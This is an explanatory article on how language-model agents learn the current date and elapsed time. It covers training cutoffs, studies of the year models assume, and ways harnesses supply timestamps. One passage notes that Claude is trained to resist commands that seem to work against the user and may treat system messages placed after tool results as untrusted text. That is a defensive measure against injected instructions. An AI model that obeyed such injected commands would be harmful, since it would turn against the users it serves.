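# How language-model agents know the date and how much time has passed

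## Why a language model has no clock

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. It answers a question by generating a likely continuation of the text, piece by piece. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can search the web, run programs or send messages over many steps. The model has no clock, so it can reliably give a correct date or duration only when the text it is given states one or offers good clues. Agents therefore make mistakes about time that a person with a watch and a calendar would rarely make, such as naming the wrong year, relying on old search results, resuming a week-old task as if the user had just left, or stopping an hour-long task after ten minutes.

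In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, ran into a mild version of this problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of people on Reddit whom Claude had told to go to bed, sometimes several times in one conversation. One wrote that Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and offered to carry on "in the morning". Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the habit a "bit of a character tic" on 11 May and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. McAllister added that Claude often has the time wrong, according to Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026). IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) adds that McAllister had also received the advice in the daytime, and found it useful when it was right.

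The explanations for why Claude gives the advice are untested conjecture. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that the model was repeating phrases from its training data, which often mentions people needing sleep. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded a small AI laboratory, proposed that the cause was hidden instructions or a conversation so long that it had nearly filled the space available to the model. Users suspected that the advice was meant to protect their wellbeing or save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought both unlikely, partly because Claude receives no information about how much a person has been using it. The wrong hour is easier to explain, because a model doesn't have the current time unless somebody writes it into the text.

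### What a model works from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token well. The weights then stay the same from day to day while people use the model, and conversations don't change them.

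Because a model's weights are fixed, its knowledge stops at some point. The training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1 is June 2026. The model was already about two months behind when Anthropic published its standing instructions on 1 September, and it falls further behind every day it stays in use.

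Anything newer than the training data has to come through the context, which is all the text the model can refer to while generating a reply. Anthropic's beginners' tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* divides everything Claude knows between the weights and the context. A fact about the present moment cannot be in the weights, so if it is not in the context, the model can only guess.

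The user writes only part of the context. Much of the rest comes from the harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and runs its actions. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two programs for delegating computer work, are harnesses. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of how well agents manage their own running time, uses "agent" to mean the model and its harness together. Distinguishing the model from the harness is useful here because the harness runs on a computer that has a clock.

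A harness can give the model the time in several ways. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. The system prompt for Fable 5.1, published in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has a single slot near the end for the current date and time. That prompt serves Anthropic's own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts do not apply to the company's programming interface (API), through which other developers' software uses the model. Those developers have to supply the date themselves. A harness can also attach a timestamp, a written date and time, to a message, record or tool result. Or it can offer a clock tool, a function that the model can call to read the current date and time. To call a tool, the model generates a text request in an agreed format, and the harness carries it out and adds the result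 to the context.

### What arrives with a message

When a user writes to an agent, roughly this happens:

1. The harness receives the new message.
2. It assembles one long text from the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, the earlier messages and replies, the results of earlier tool calls and, at the end, the new message.
3. It sends all of this to the model.
4. The model generates a token, adds it to the text, generates the next token from the longer text, and continues until it has finished a reply or a tool call.
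5. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and goes back to step 3.
6. After a reply, the harness shows it to the user. The model then computes nothing for this conversation until another message comes.

Step 3 surprises many people, who imagine that the model stays in the conversation and waits. Anthropic's API is stateless by default, so it keeps nothing from one request to the next and the developer sends the whole history each time. In the examples in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, each message in that history has a role (who wrote it) and content, but no field for the time.

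In one of those examples, a user greets Claude, Claude returns the greeting, and the user asks for a description of language models. Whether the user asks one second after the greeting or an hour later, the request is the same, character for character. The same text passes through the same weights and gives the same probabilities for the next token. The replies may still differ in wording, because models usually pick among likely tokens partly at random, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at the least random setting. But the delay doesn't cause the difference, because nothing in the text the model receives reflects it.

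*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as alternating between an active state, in which it processes input and generates output, and a standby state, in which it computes nothing. Clues about a standby period can come only from the next input, such as a user writing "back from lunch". The length of the message is a poor guide to how much time has passed. As Wang and colleagues point out, one person may think for ten minutes over a single line while another pastes in a long document within a second.

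The order of the text does not show how much time has passed either. A model has information about which token comes before which, but two consecutive tokens have the same positions whether they were written a moment or a month apart. The length of the gap can change what the agent should do. A saved copy of a web page may be good after a minute and useless after a day, and a background job may still be running or may have finished long ago.

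*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) turned such cases into a test. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, read a description of, say, a cache or a deadline and had to choose the right action, which depended on how many seconds had passed. It received that number through a channel outside the text, using added components trained for this purpose. With the correct number, the model chose correctly 93 percent of the time. Without it, accuracy fell to 55 percent, because the text alone was not enough to settle the answer. When the numbers were shuffled between questions, accuracy fell to 33 percent, because the model acted on the wrong time.

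The computers around a model do keep time. Anthropic offers an optional service that stores a conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, and the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. The service therefore times the gap between requests, but a developer who wants the model to account for that gap still has to add it to the context.

### What time information a model can have

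According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model can get the usual length of human tasks from its training data and the current time from a timestamp, if there is one, but it has no information about its own speed or how much time has passed while it generates. An agent also faces delays outside the model, such as a slow tool or an absent user, which the model can detect only if the harness records them.

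| Information | Available to the model? | Where it comes from, or why it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How long a task usually takes a person | Yes | Descriptions in the training data |
| Current date and time | If supplied | System prompt, timestamp or clock tool |
| Length of the user's silence | If supplied | Timestamps on the messages before and after it |
| How long a tool ran | If supplied | A duration or timestamps in the tool's result |
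| Its own generation speed | No | Depends on hardware, load and settings outside the text |
| Time elapsed while it generates | No | No new outside input arrives until it stops |

The last two rows describe a model with no outside timing information. A harness can time a reply and report the figure before the next step, and an agent with a clock tool can check the time before and after a stretch of work. In both cases, the model gets the information only after a stretch of generation has ended. During that stretch, it can judge elapsed time only from the tokens it has produced so far.

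A model might be able to count those tokens and convert them to seconds. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by showing six openly available models, including Llama-3.1-8B and QwQ-32B, 300 pairs of conversations and asking which reply had taken longer to generate. With no timing information except the texts, the models were right between 67 and 92 percent of the time, so they do connect more text with more time. However, the researchers had told them that one model wrote both replies at a constant speed, so they did not have to work out the speed, which is the hard part. Ranking two texts by length is also much easier than estimating how many seconds either took.

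Converting a token count into elapsed time requires knowing the seconds per token, which depends more on the installation than on the model. In Garikaparthi's illustration, 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds (0.02 seconds per token) on an A100, a graphics chip for data centres, 8 seconds (0.04) through an API with network delay, and 20 seconds (0.1) on a consumer graphics card running a compressed model. Even a model that correctly identified itself could not work out its speed from its name, because some providers now sell the same model at several speeds.

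The human durations in the first row, which a model does have, can mislead it. Two hours may be a sensible estimate for a programmer but far too long for a model that finishes the same code in a minute. In Garikaparthi's experiments, GPT-5 and GPT-4o overestimated their own times severalfold.

### How the seconds add up

For an agent, generation is only part of the running time. Each step consists of the model generating some text and, usually, the harness running a tool. If step *i* takes *gᵢ* seconds of generation and *uᵢ* seconds of tool use, a run of *n* steps takes

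T = (g₁ + u₁) + (g₂ + u₂) + … + (gₙ + uₙ)

Wang and colleagues calculate generation time as the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token. In practice, *gᵢ* also includes the wait before the first token, which depends on the length of the input and on the network. If several tools run at once, *uᵢ* is the time until the last one the agent needs finishes. If the agent asks the user for permission, that wait counts too.

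Suppose an agent repairs a program in three steps. It writes 200 tokens and runs a set of tests, writes 600 tokens and runs the tests again, then writes a closing message of 200 tokens. Each test run takes 90 seconds. At 0.02 seconds per token, the 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds and the whole job takes 200. At 0.1 seconds per token, the job takes 280 seconds. If the model runs at the faster speed but the tests run on a slow machine, where each run takes ten minutes, the job takes 1,220 seconds, a little over twenty minutes. The agent's transcript could be identical in all three cases unless the test program prints its running time. The length of a transcript is therefore a poor guide to the length of a job, because a tool may return the single word "passed" whether it ran for a second or an hour.

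### The four quantities an agent needs

An agent that needs to "know the time" may need any of four things, and supplying one does not supply the others.

Today's date is a single reading from an outside clock. The day is precise enough for many purposes, if the time zone is right. An agent that isn't given the date has to assume one, usually one suggested by its training data. If a user then asks it to find a flight for "next Friday", it may search for a Friday last year.

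To work out how old a piece of information is, an agent needs to know the current time and the time the information was recorded. An agent that found an available hotel room at nine in the morning and still offers it at four in the afternoon may know the correct date, but its information is stale, meaning it was true when recorded and may no longer be. How precisely the agent needs to know the age depends on the subject, since an address can stay correct for years and a share price for seconds. An agent's own notes can also go stale. In Anthropic's tutorial, Claude writes down a preference on Tuesday, and the note enters the context of a new conversation on Thursday. A preference will probably still hold after two days, but an undated note from Tuesday that "the server is down" will look current on Thursday.

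Elapsed time is the current time minus the start time, so measuring it requires a record of when the work began. A date in the system prompt doesn't help with this. The usual error is to state a wrong duration confidently. For example, GPT-4o gave Garikaparthi a time of "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

If the user sets a deadline, the time remaining is the deadline minus the current time. If the user sets an allowance, such as one hour of work, it is the allowance minus the time spent. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give the example of an agent that stops after ten minutes when the user asked for an hour's work. An agent can just as easily make the opposite error and start a forty-minute test with fifteen minutes left before a deadline. Even with an accurate clock, it would have needed to forecast how long its remaining tokens would take to write and its remaining tools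 would take to run.

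## What date a model assumes when it is not told

If a user asks a model how old someone born in 1990 is, and nothing in the context gives the date, the model has to assume a current year to answer. There are three ways to find out which year it assumes.

The simplest way to find out what date a model assumes is to ask it what year it is. You can also have it continue a sentence that starts with "In 2024 there" and see whether it uses the past tense, which shows whether it writes as if 2024 is over. Or you can quiz it on events with known dates and find the point after which it stops answering correctly. A quiz measures where the model's knowledge ends, so it is only indirect evidence of the date the model assumes.

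Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tried all three, mainly on small, openly available models. They found that the year a model states is largely separate from the year its verb tenses imply, and that changing one usually doesn't change the other.

### The year in a model's verbs

Developers usually train a model in two phases. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies then turns it into an assistant. A base model often fails to answer questions, but the verb test works on both base models and assistants because both write verbs.

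The test prompt is "In [year] there". After "In 1960 there", a model will almost always continue with "was" or "were". The researchers ran through the years and looked for the first one at which

P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

where P is the probability the model gives to each word coming next. That year is the model's associative current year. Present and future forms count together because English often uses the present for scheduled events, as in "In 2025 there is an election". In every base model tested, these five words took more than 90 percent of the probability on average, so little is lost by ignoring the rest. Six other sentence patterns produced a similar switch from past to present.

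In 13 base models, including versions of Pythia, OLMo and Llama, the associative current year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight and was one year late in one. Including a month in the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. OLMo2-7B, which was then five years late, accounted for more than half of the remaining error.

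An older method, applied to the same 13 models, was off by 2.71 years on average. The method, from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Text that closely resembles the training data has low perplexity. Cheng and colleagues collected versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and looked for the month with the lowest perplexity. For models trained on a collection of text called the Pile, that month was March 2020, which is also the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For RedPajama, it was in mid-2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

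The cause was old text in new training data. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the deduplication filters had missed near-copies. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which version of a source a model knows best, so some of the 2.71 years is a real gap between that version and the training cutoff.

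A model's verb tenses also follow its training data. OLMo2 is pre-trained in two stages on different text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often "In [year] there" came before each tense in samples from both stages. The counts implied a current year of 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. After the second stage, the associative current year had moved from 2021 to 2023 for OLMo2-1B and from 2022 to 2024 for OLMo2-7B. Later fine-tuning hardly changed either model's year.

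### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" (Base models got versions to complete, such as "Today, the year is".)

A base model does not consistently assume one year. Across prompts, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6 percent. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, with an average probability of 60 percent. This could be because the pre-training data ends in 2023 or because 2023 was the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

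The researchers fine-tuned the same base model on altered copies of the examples. In one copy, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, leaving 76 percent of the data. The resulting model consistently output 2021, though with a probability of only 19 percent. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the model settle on one year, but not to move its answer to 2023.

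Eight other copies had every four-digit number shifted by a fixed amount, ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The year each model gave moved by the same amount, to within a year. The model trained on the copy shifted forward 200 years gave the year as 2223.

The model still switched verb tense at 2022. Fine-tuning on shifted years moved that switch only when the target year was a few years or decades ahead. The associative current year, which is the year implied by verb tense, reached 2029 for a target of 2029, 2040 for 2041 and 2050 for 2058. It stayed at 2020 for all four past targets, which ranged from 1988 to 2017.

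### Where the two years come from inside the model

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every token. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers looked for a single quantity within those numbers that determines whether the model treats a year as past. They ran the model on a sentence with one year, saved the quantity, and inserted it while the model processed the same sentence with a different year. If the quantity determines the tense, the verb should change to match the first year.

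Replacing the model's internal quantity for one year with its value for another reliably produced the tense the new year called for, when the swap was made at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. Swapping a randomly chosen quantity produced that tense only 14 percent of the time, which is the share of cases where both years called for the same tense anyway. The quantity also responded to numbers that only look like years. In the early layers, a value taken from the number 1789 in arithmetic worked almost as well as one taken from a date.

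The researchers then switched off parts of the model, a few layers at a time. In the verb test, the parts processing the year itself mattered most, much as when a model recalls a fact about a named person or place. When the prompt asked for the current year, the parts that mattered most depended on the wording. They were often the ones processing the prompt's first token, even when that token had nothing to do with time. The stated year therefore seems to have no single source in the model, and to come from different parts than the verbs do. But these experiments used only one model, and the method could have missed a shared source.

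### Attempts to change the year

The easiest way to change a model's current year is to write it in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the prompt "The current year is [target year]" with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned with years in its system prompts stated the target year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its associative current year, the year implied by its verbs, matched the target in 1.7 percent. For a version fine-tuned without such prompts, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 percent. Fine-tuning with dated system prompts therefore made the model better at stating the year when asked but barely improved the match in its verbs. Whatever the prompt, the associative current year stayed between 2019 and 2030.

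The prompting test was repeated on two newer model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The size in each model's name is in billions of parameters (weights).

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Verb tenses matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
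| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Larger models were not reliably better at stating the year they had just been given. Gemma 3 27B did far worse than Gemma 3 12B. But nearly all of the years tested would never appear in a real system prompt, so a low score may not mean that a model would have trouble with a plausible date.

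The researchers also edited the weights of OLMo2-1B, using methods designed to change one association and leave the rest alone. Editing the stated year moved it to exactly the target year in all eight cases, but the verbs still switched tense between 2020 and 2023. Editing the verbs moved the associative current year to within six years of every target, with five exact matches, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

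It is unclear how far these results apply to large deployed models, because none of the models tested was a leading commercial system. The verb test also looks only at the next word of an unfinished sentence, and nobody checked whether an agent whose verb tenses fit an earlier year also books the wrong flight or miscalculates an age. The results show that a correct answer to "what year is it?" is weak evidence that the model will use that year in everything else it writes, but they don't show that a date in the system prompt fails in practice. A developer should test the task itself, for instance by asking whether a conference held last month is over.

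*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding for a larger model, GPT-5, which was asked to predict past economic figures, such as the inflation rate for June 2023. In 39 percent of its answers, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome already. That share fell to 1 percent when the prompt included an instruction to assume a date just before the month in question. Accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 percent, so the instruction had not removed GPT-5's knowledge of the outcomes.

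### Where a model's knowledge ends

Asking a model about the latest in a series of events, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics, is an obvious but poor way to test its knowledge of dated events. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 models about 18 such recurring facts. The base models gave the answer that was current at their training cutoff 4 percent of the time, and an older answer that had once been correct 81 percent of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer more than half the questions.

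Questions about particular events that nobody could have predicted work better. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 such questions, about seven for each week, written from news stories of 2021 to 2025. One is about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human judges. An algorithm then searched the scores, in date order, for sudden, lasting drops.

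The researchers compared these drops with the cutoff each developer had published and the one each model gave when asked. Some of their results:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own claim | Measured drop or drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
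| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | None published | November 2024 | February 2023, July 2024 |

The training cutoffs that developers stated were usually closer to the measured cutoffs than the ones the models gave. But the average score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.72 to 0.19 on questions about the period starting ten months before its stated cutoff. It still tried to answer about two-thirds of these later questions, so it probably invented some answers.

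Several models have two drops. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Of the 35 models Pęzik and colleagues tested, 13, from nine companies, have a drop in February 2023. It seems most likely that the questions became harder at that point, or that something changed in the web text all these companies use, though the earlier drop may mark the end of a first phase of training, as Pęzik and colleagues suggest. The date of the last drop is therefore the safer estimate of a model's cutoff.

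The measured date also depends on the subject tested. Qian and colleagues used 2,226 US financial facts, such as monthly exchange rates and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B did little better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, two years before its knowledge of news ran out. GPT-4o's knowledge of the financial facts ended in early 2023 instead of October 2023. GPT-5's lasted until the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. GPT-5 gave October 2024 as its own cutoff.

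Forecasting questions offer another check on a model's cutoff, because a model that has read about the outcome will seem to forecast unusually well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) scored forecasts by their squared error, where 0 is perfect. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at January 2025. The later questions were about as hard for people as the earlier ones, with a human error of 0.23 before the models' cutoffs and 0.24 after.

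### Why models often place their cutoff too early

In the full *LLMLagBench* comparison, developers had published a cutoff for 23 of the models. When asked for their cutoff, 17 of those models gave a date that was too early, by between a month and about three years. The other six gave the published date.

One probable cause is that the models' training data included conversations in which ChatGPT gave its cutoff date, or articles quoting it. That date, September 2021, was the true cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Both sizes of gpt-oss gave the same date, as did the open model OpenChat 3.5 and, in some answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nobody has tested this explanation for these models, but the shifted-year experiments with OLMo2 show that the dates in fine-tuning examples can determine the date a model gives.

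Training data also contains little about the last months before the cutoff. People keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so most of what will be written about the latest months doesn't exist yet when a developer collects the data. Old pages in new web crawls further increase the share of text about earlier periods. A model that judged its cutoff by how much it knew about each month would therefore guess too early.

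Anthropic's documentation allows for this by giving two dates, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and the end of the training data. *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the cutoff is February 2025, and *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data.

Models can also understate what they know. On a set of financial facts chosen to be hard to guess, GPT-5 got 76 percent right but claimed to know only 38 percent. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 61 percent right, when chance would give about 27 percent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onward, in keeping with its stated cutoff, and warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past such a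 date. A model's denial that it knows about an event is therefore weak evidence that the event came after its cutoff.

A model that assumes too early a date can treat past events as future ones. In September 2025, Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024. The model replied that that month had not arrived yet, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. A model may also reject a correct date from the user, as Gemini 3 did in November 2025.

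### A sensible guess without a clock

Since a model is already behind at its release and falls further behind in use, the year of its training cutoff is usually a poor guess at the present, even if the model has the cutoff right. A better guess is

today ≈ training cutoff + lag to release + half the time in service

If people use the model evenly throughout its service, assuming the date is the midpoint of that period gives the smallest average error. If use is heaviest soon after release, the assumed date should be earlier.

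As an illustration, take Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose service is over:

1. Its training data ends in July 2025.
2. Its identifier carries the date 29 September 2025. Taking that as the release date, the lag was about two months.
3. Anthropic retired it on 30 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, so it was in service for 14 months. Half of that is seven months.
4. The guess is therefore the end of April 2026.

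Sonnet 4.5 would have been right on 22 percent of its days in service if it had always answered "2025", and on the other 78 percent if it had always answered "2026".

This calculation uses hindsight, since a model can't have its own release and retirement dates in its training data. It has to estimate them from earlier models, whose release lags and service lives vary. Claude Opus 3 had training data up to August 2023, an identifier dated 29 February 2024 and a retirement date of 5 January 2026, which gives a six-month lag before release and 22 months in service. With those figures, the guess for Sonnet 4.5 would be the end of December 2026, a month after its retirement. 2026 would still be the best guess for the year, but the month would be badly off. An honest answer would be "probably 2026, but I can't be sure without a clock".

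A model can also be wrong about its own training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 placed its cutoff nine months before the date Anthropic gives, an error larger than either of these lags. Models often guess too early, so a model that is unsure of its cutoff should lean towards a later date.

A model that is not told the date can have only slightly better than even odds of guessing the year correctly. Claude Fable 5 has a cutoff of January 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a release date of 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027. If Anthropic retires it on that day, "2026" will be right for about 56 percent of its service and "2027" for the rest.

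## Giving an agent the date and getting it to use it

A model that has to guess the year may be right little more than half the time, so the harness should supply the date. It can put the date in the system prompt, attach a timestamp to each message, offer a clock tool or let the model search the web. Each method has its own drawbacks and failures, and none guarantees that the model will use the date once it has it.

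### Four ways to supply the date

The date usually goes in the system prompt, where it takes up a few tokens and the model has it before generating anything. But a harness often writes the system prompt once, when the session starts. In that case, an agent that begins work at 11 pm on Monday will still have Monday's date when the user asks on Tuesday morning what is due today.

Rewriting the system prompt to correct the date is expensive because it loses the savings from prompt caching. The harness resends the whole conversation with each request, so the provider can store its processing of the earlier text and reuse it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that Claude Code pays a lower rate for text the API has already processed. The discount covers only text that is identical from the beginning, so a change near the top makes everything after it count as new. For example, if cached text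 costs a tenth of the normal price, rereading a 100,000-token conversation costs as much as 10,000 new tokens when the opening is unchanged, but the full 100,000 when a clock in the system prompt has moved on by a minute.

Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* lists a detailed timestamp in the fixed part of the prompt among the things that once broke Claude Code's cache. A plain date does much less harm, since it changes only at midnight. Claude Code now leaves the system prompt unchanged and adds a short tagged reminder to the next user message or tool result.

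Other developers can do something similar by adding a system message partway through a conversation, which Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes. This message has more authority than a user's message and overrides earlier system instructions that conflict with it. Anthropic advises developers to phrase such messages as facts, because it trains Claude to resist commands that seem to work against the user. "The date is now 6 December" is therefore better than "ignore the earlier date". If a system message comes straight after a tool result, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may treat it as untrusted text and ignore it, so a developer who updates the date there should test that the update works.

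Timestamps on messages avoid the caching problem. *Prompt cache optimization* describes an agent whose developers moved the time from the system prompt to a prefix on every user message, such as "[2024-06-14 15:42:00 CST]". The prefix adds 25 characters per message and lets the model work out the gaps between messages. The method fails when the user is silent for a long time. After six hours of running tools, an agent has only the time of the user's last message, unless the harness also timestamps tool results.

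The prefix in that example has another flaw. "CST" can mean Central Standard Time in North America or China Standard Time, which are 14 hours apart. A numerical offset such as UTC+8 is unambiguous. (UTC is the international reference time from which time zones count.)

Time zones can spoil any of the four methods, because servers often keep UTC. CNOE's *Date handling guide* (2025), written for a set of open-source agents that use UTC by default, includes dates that are "off by hours or days" in its list of known problems. How often the date is wrong is easy to work out:

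share of the day with the wrong date = hours between local time and UTC ÷ 24

Los Angeles is eight hours behind UTC in winter, so the UTC date is wrong there from 4 pm to midnight. At 5 pm there on 31 December 2026, an agent that has only the UTC date will also get the year wrong. Tokyo is nine hours ahead of UTC, so the UTC date is wrong there from midnight to 9 am.

A clock tool returns the current time whenever the model calls it, but it adds a tool description to every request and an extra round trip for each reading. The main failure is that the model never calls it, since a model that already assumes a year is unlikely to check. CNOE removed its agents' date tool and had the harness insert the date automatically, according to its *Date Handling in AI Platform Engineering Agents*. Another agent's developers did the opposite in a code change labelled *perf*. To keep the system prompt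 stable, they left only the user's time zone in it, with an instruction to call a status tool when the agent needs the time. This protects the cache, but it depends on the model recognising when it needs the time. It is safer to put the date and time zone in the context and leave only the exact hour to the tool. Even then, an agent may read the clock and ignore the result.

Web search is a poor way to find the date. It is slow, and the newest article it finds shows only that today is no earlier than the day the article came out. The model also has to write a query before it sees any results, so if it assumes that the year is 2024, it may search for "best phones 2024" and find pages that seem to confirm the assumption. Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, which Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow* reproduces, address this problem. They require the model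 to follow the date it has been given when it writes search queries, and they add, "Remember it is 2026 this year." As Tabbit points out, the application should fill in the year itself. A developer who pastes in the sentence unchanged will give the model the wrong year from 1 January 2027.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply

Anthropic handles the date and the training cutoff together. According to its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which contains the prompt of 9 November, Claude should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in. This makes clear that the present is later than the training data. Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training cutoff that it can't check.

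Sometimes the date isn't enough, and Anthropic also adds a recent fact that the model might find surprising. The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice that the company suspended two models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored them on 1 July, with an instruction not to deny this. Willison reports that the earlier prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. The model had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and it apparently mistook true statements about his later win for the same claim. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, which had a newer cutoff.

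These prompts are only a partial guide to what Claude receives in Anthropic's apps, because for current models Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In May 2026, one blogger, Jeong, complained in *Claude doesn't know what time it is* that Claude sometimes guessed the time of day, often wrongly, while Gemini and ChatGPT seemed to have it.

OpenAI adds a date to requests that come through its API. At first, this was the training cutoff. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a forum thread, an OpenAI employee confirmed that the company added a sentence about the cutoff for GPT-4o mini because the model made more mistakes about the previous year without it. Willison found that by August 2025 GPT-5 was also receiving the current date in a hidden prompt, which still applied when he supplied his own system prompt.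 OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave the date out because the model already has the current UTC date.

That advice works for a user in London in winter. In August 2025, a developer complained in *TO OPENAI* that the added date is sometimes wrong for customers elsewhere and breaks scheduling software. The developer also blamed the added cutoff for making the model refuse to answer from newer documents that an application had supplied. Developers with users in several time zones should still give the model each user's local date, labeled as local so that the two dates don't seem to contradict each other.

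The added date also interferes with testing. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, from February 2026, a developer describes a scheduling test built on search results from a single day. To give consistent results, the test needed the model to treat that day as today. The developer told four models to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 did so, but GPT-5 mini gave the date as 12 February and rated its confidence as high. This was a simple trial by one person, but it shows that a model may use the provider's date instead of the developer's.

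For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's Responses API now places top-level instructions after the conversation instead of before it, according to the company's *Prompt guidance*. OpenAI recommends using them for guidance that applies only to the current request. The user's local time fits that description, and putting it at the end of the text doesn't disturb the cache.

Google seems to leave it to the developer to supply the date. Its suggested instructions refer to a "provided current time", and a user who answered *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date* thought that the API did not supply one. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training when a prompt contradicts what it learned there. The guide's example is a prompt claiming that crabs have never existed, but a true date can also contradict old training data. Google's remedy is to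 state that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case of a model rejecting the date happened on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to the model, told it that day's date, and it did not believe him, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report.

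Gemini 3 insisted that it was still 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised that the model's search tool was switched off. Once search was on, the model looked up the headlines it had rejected and found that they were true, including one about Warren Buffett's investment in Google's parent company and one about a delay to the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It apologised and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong".

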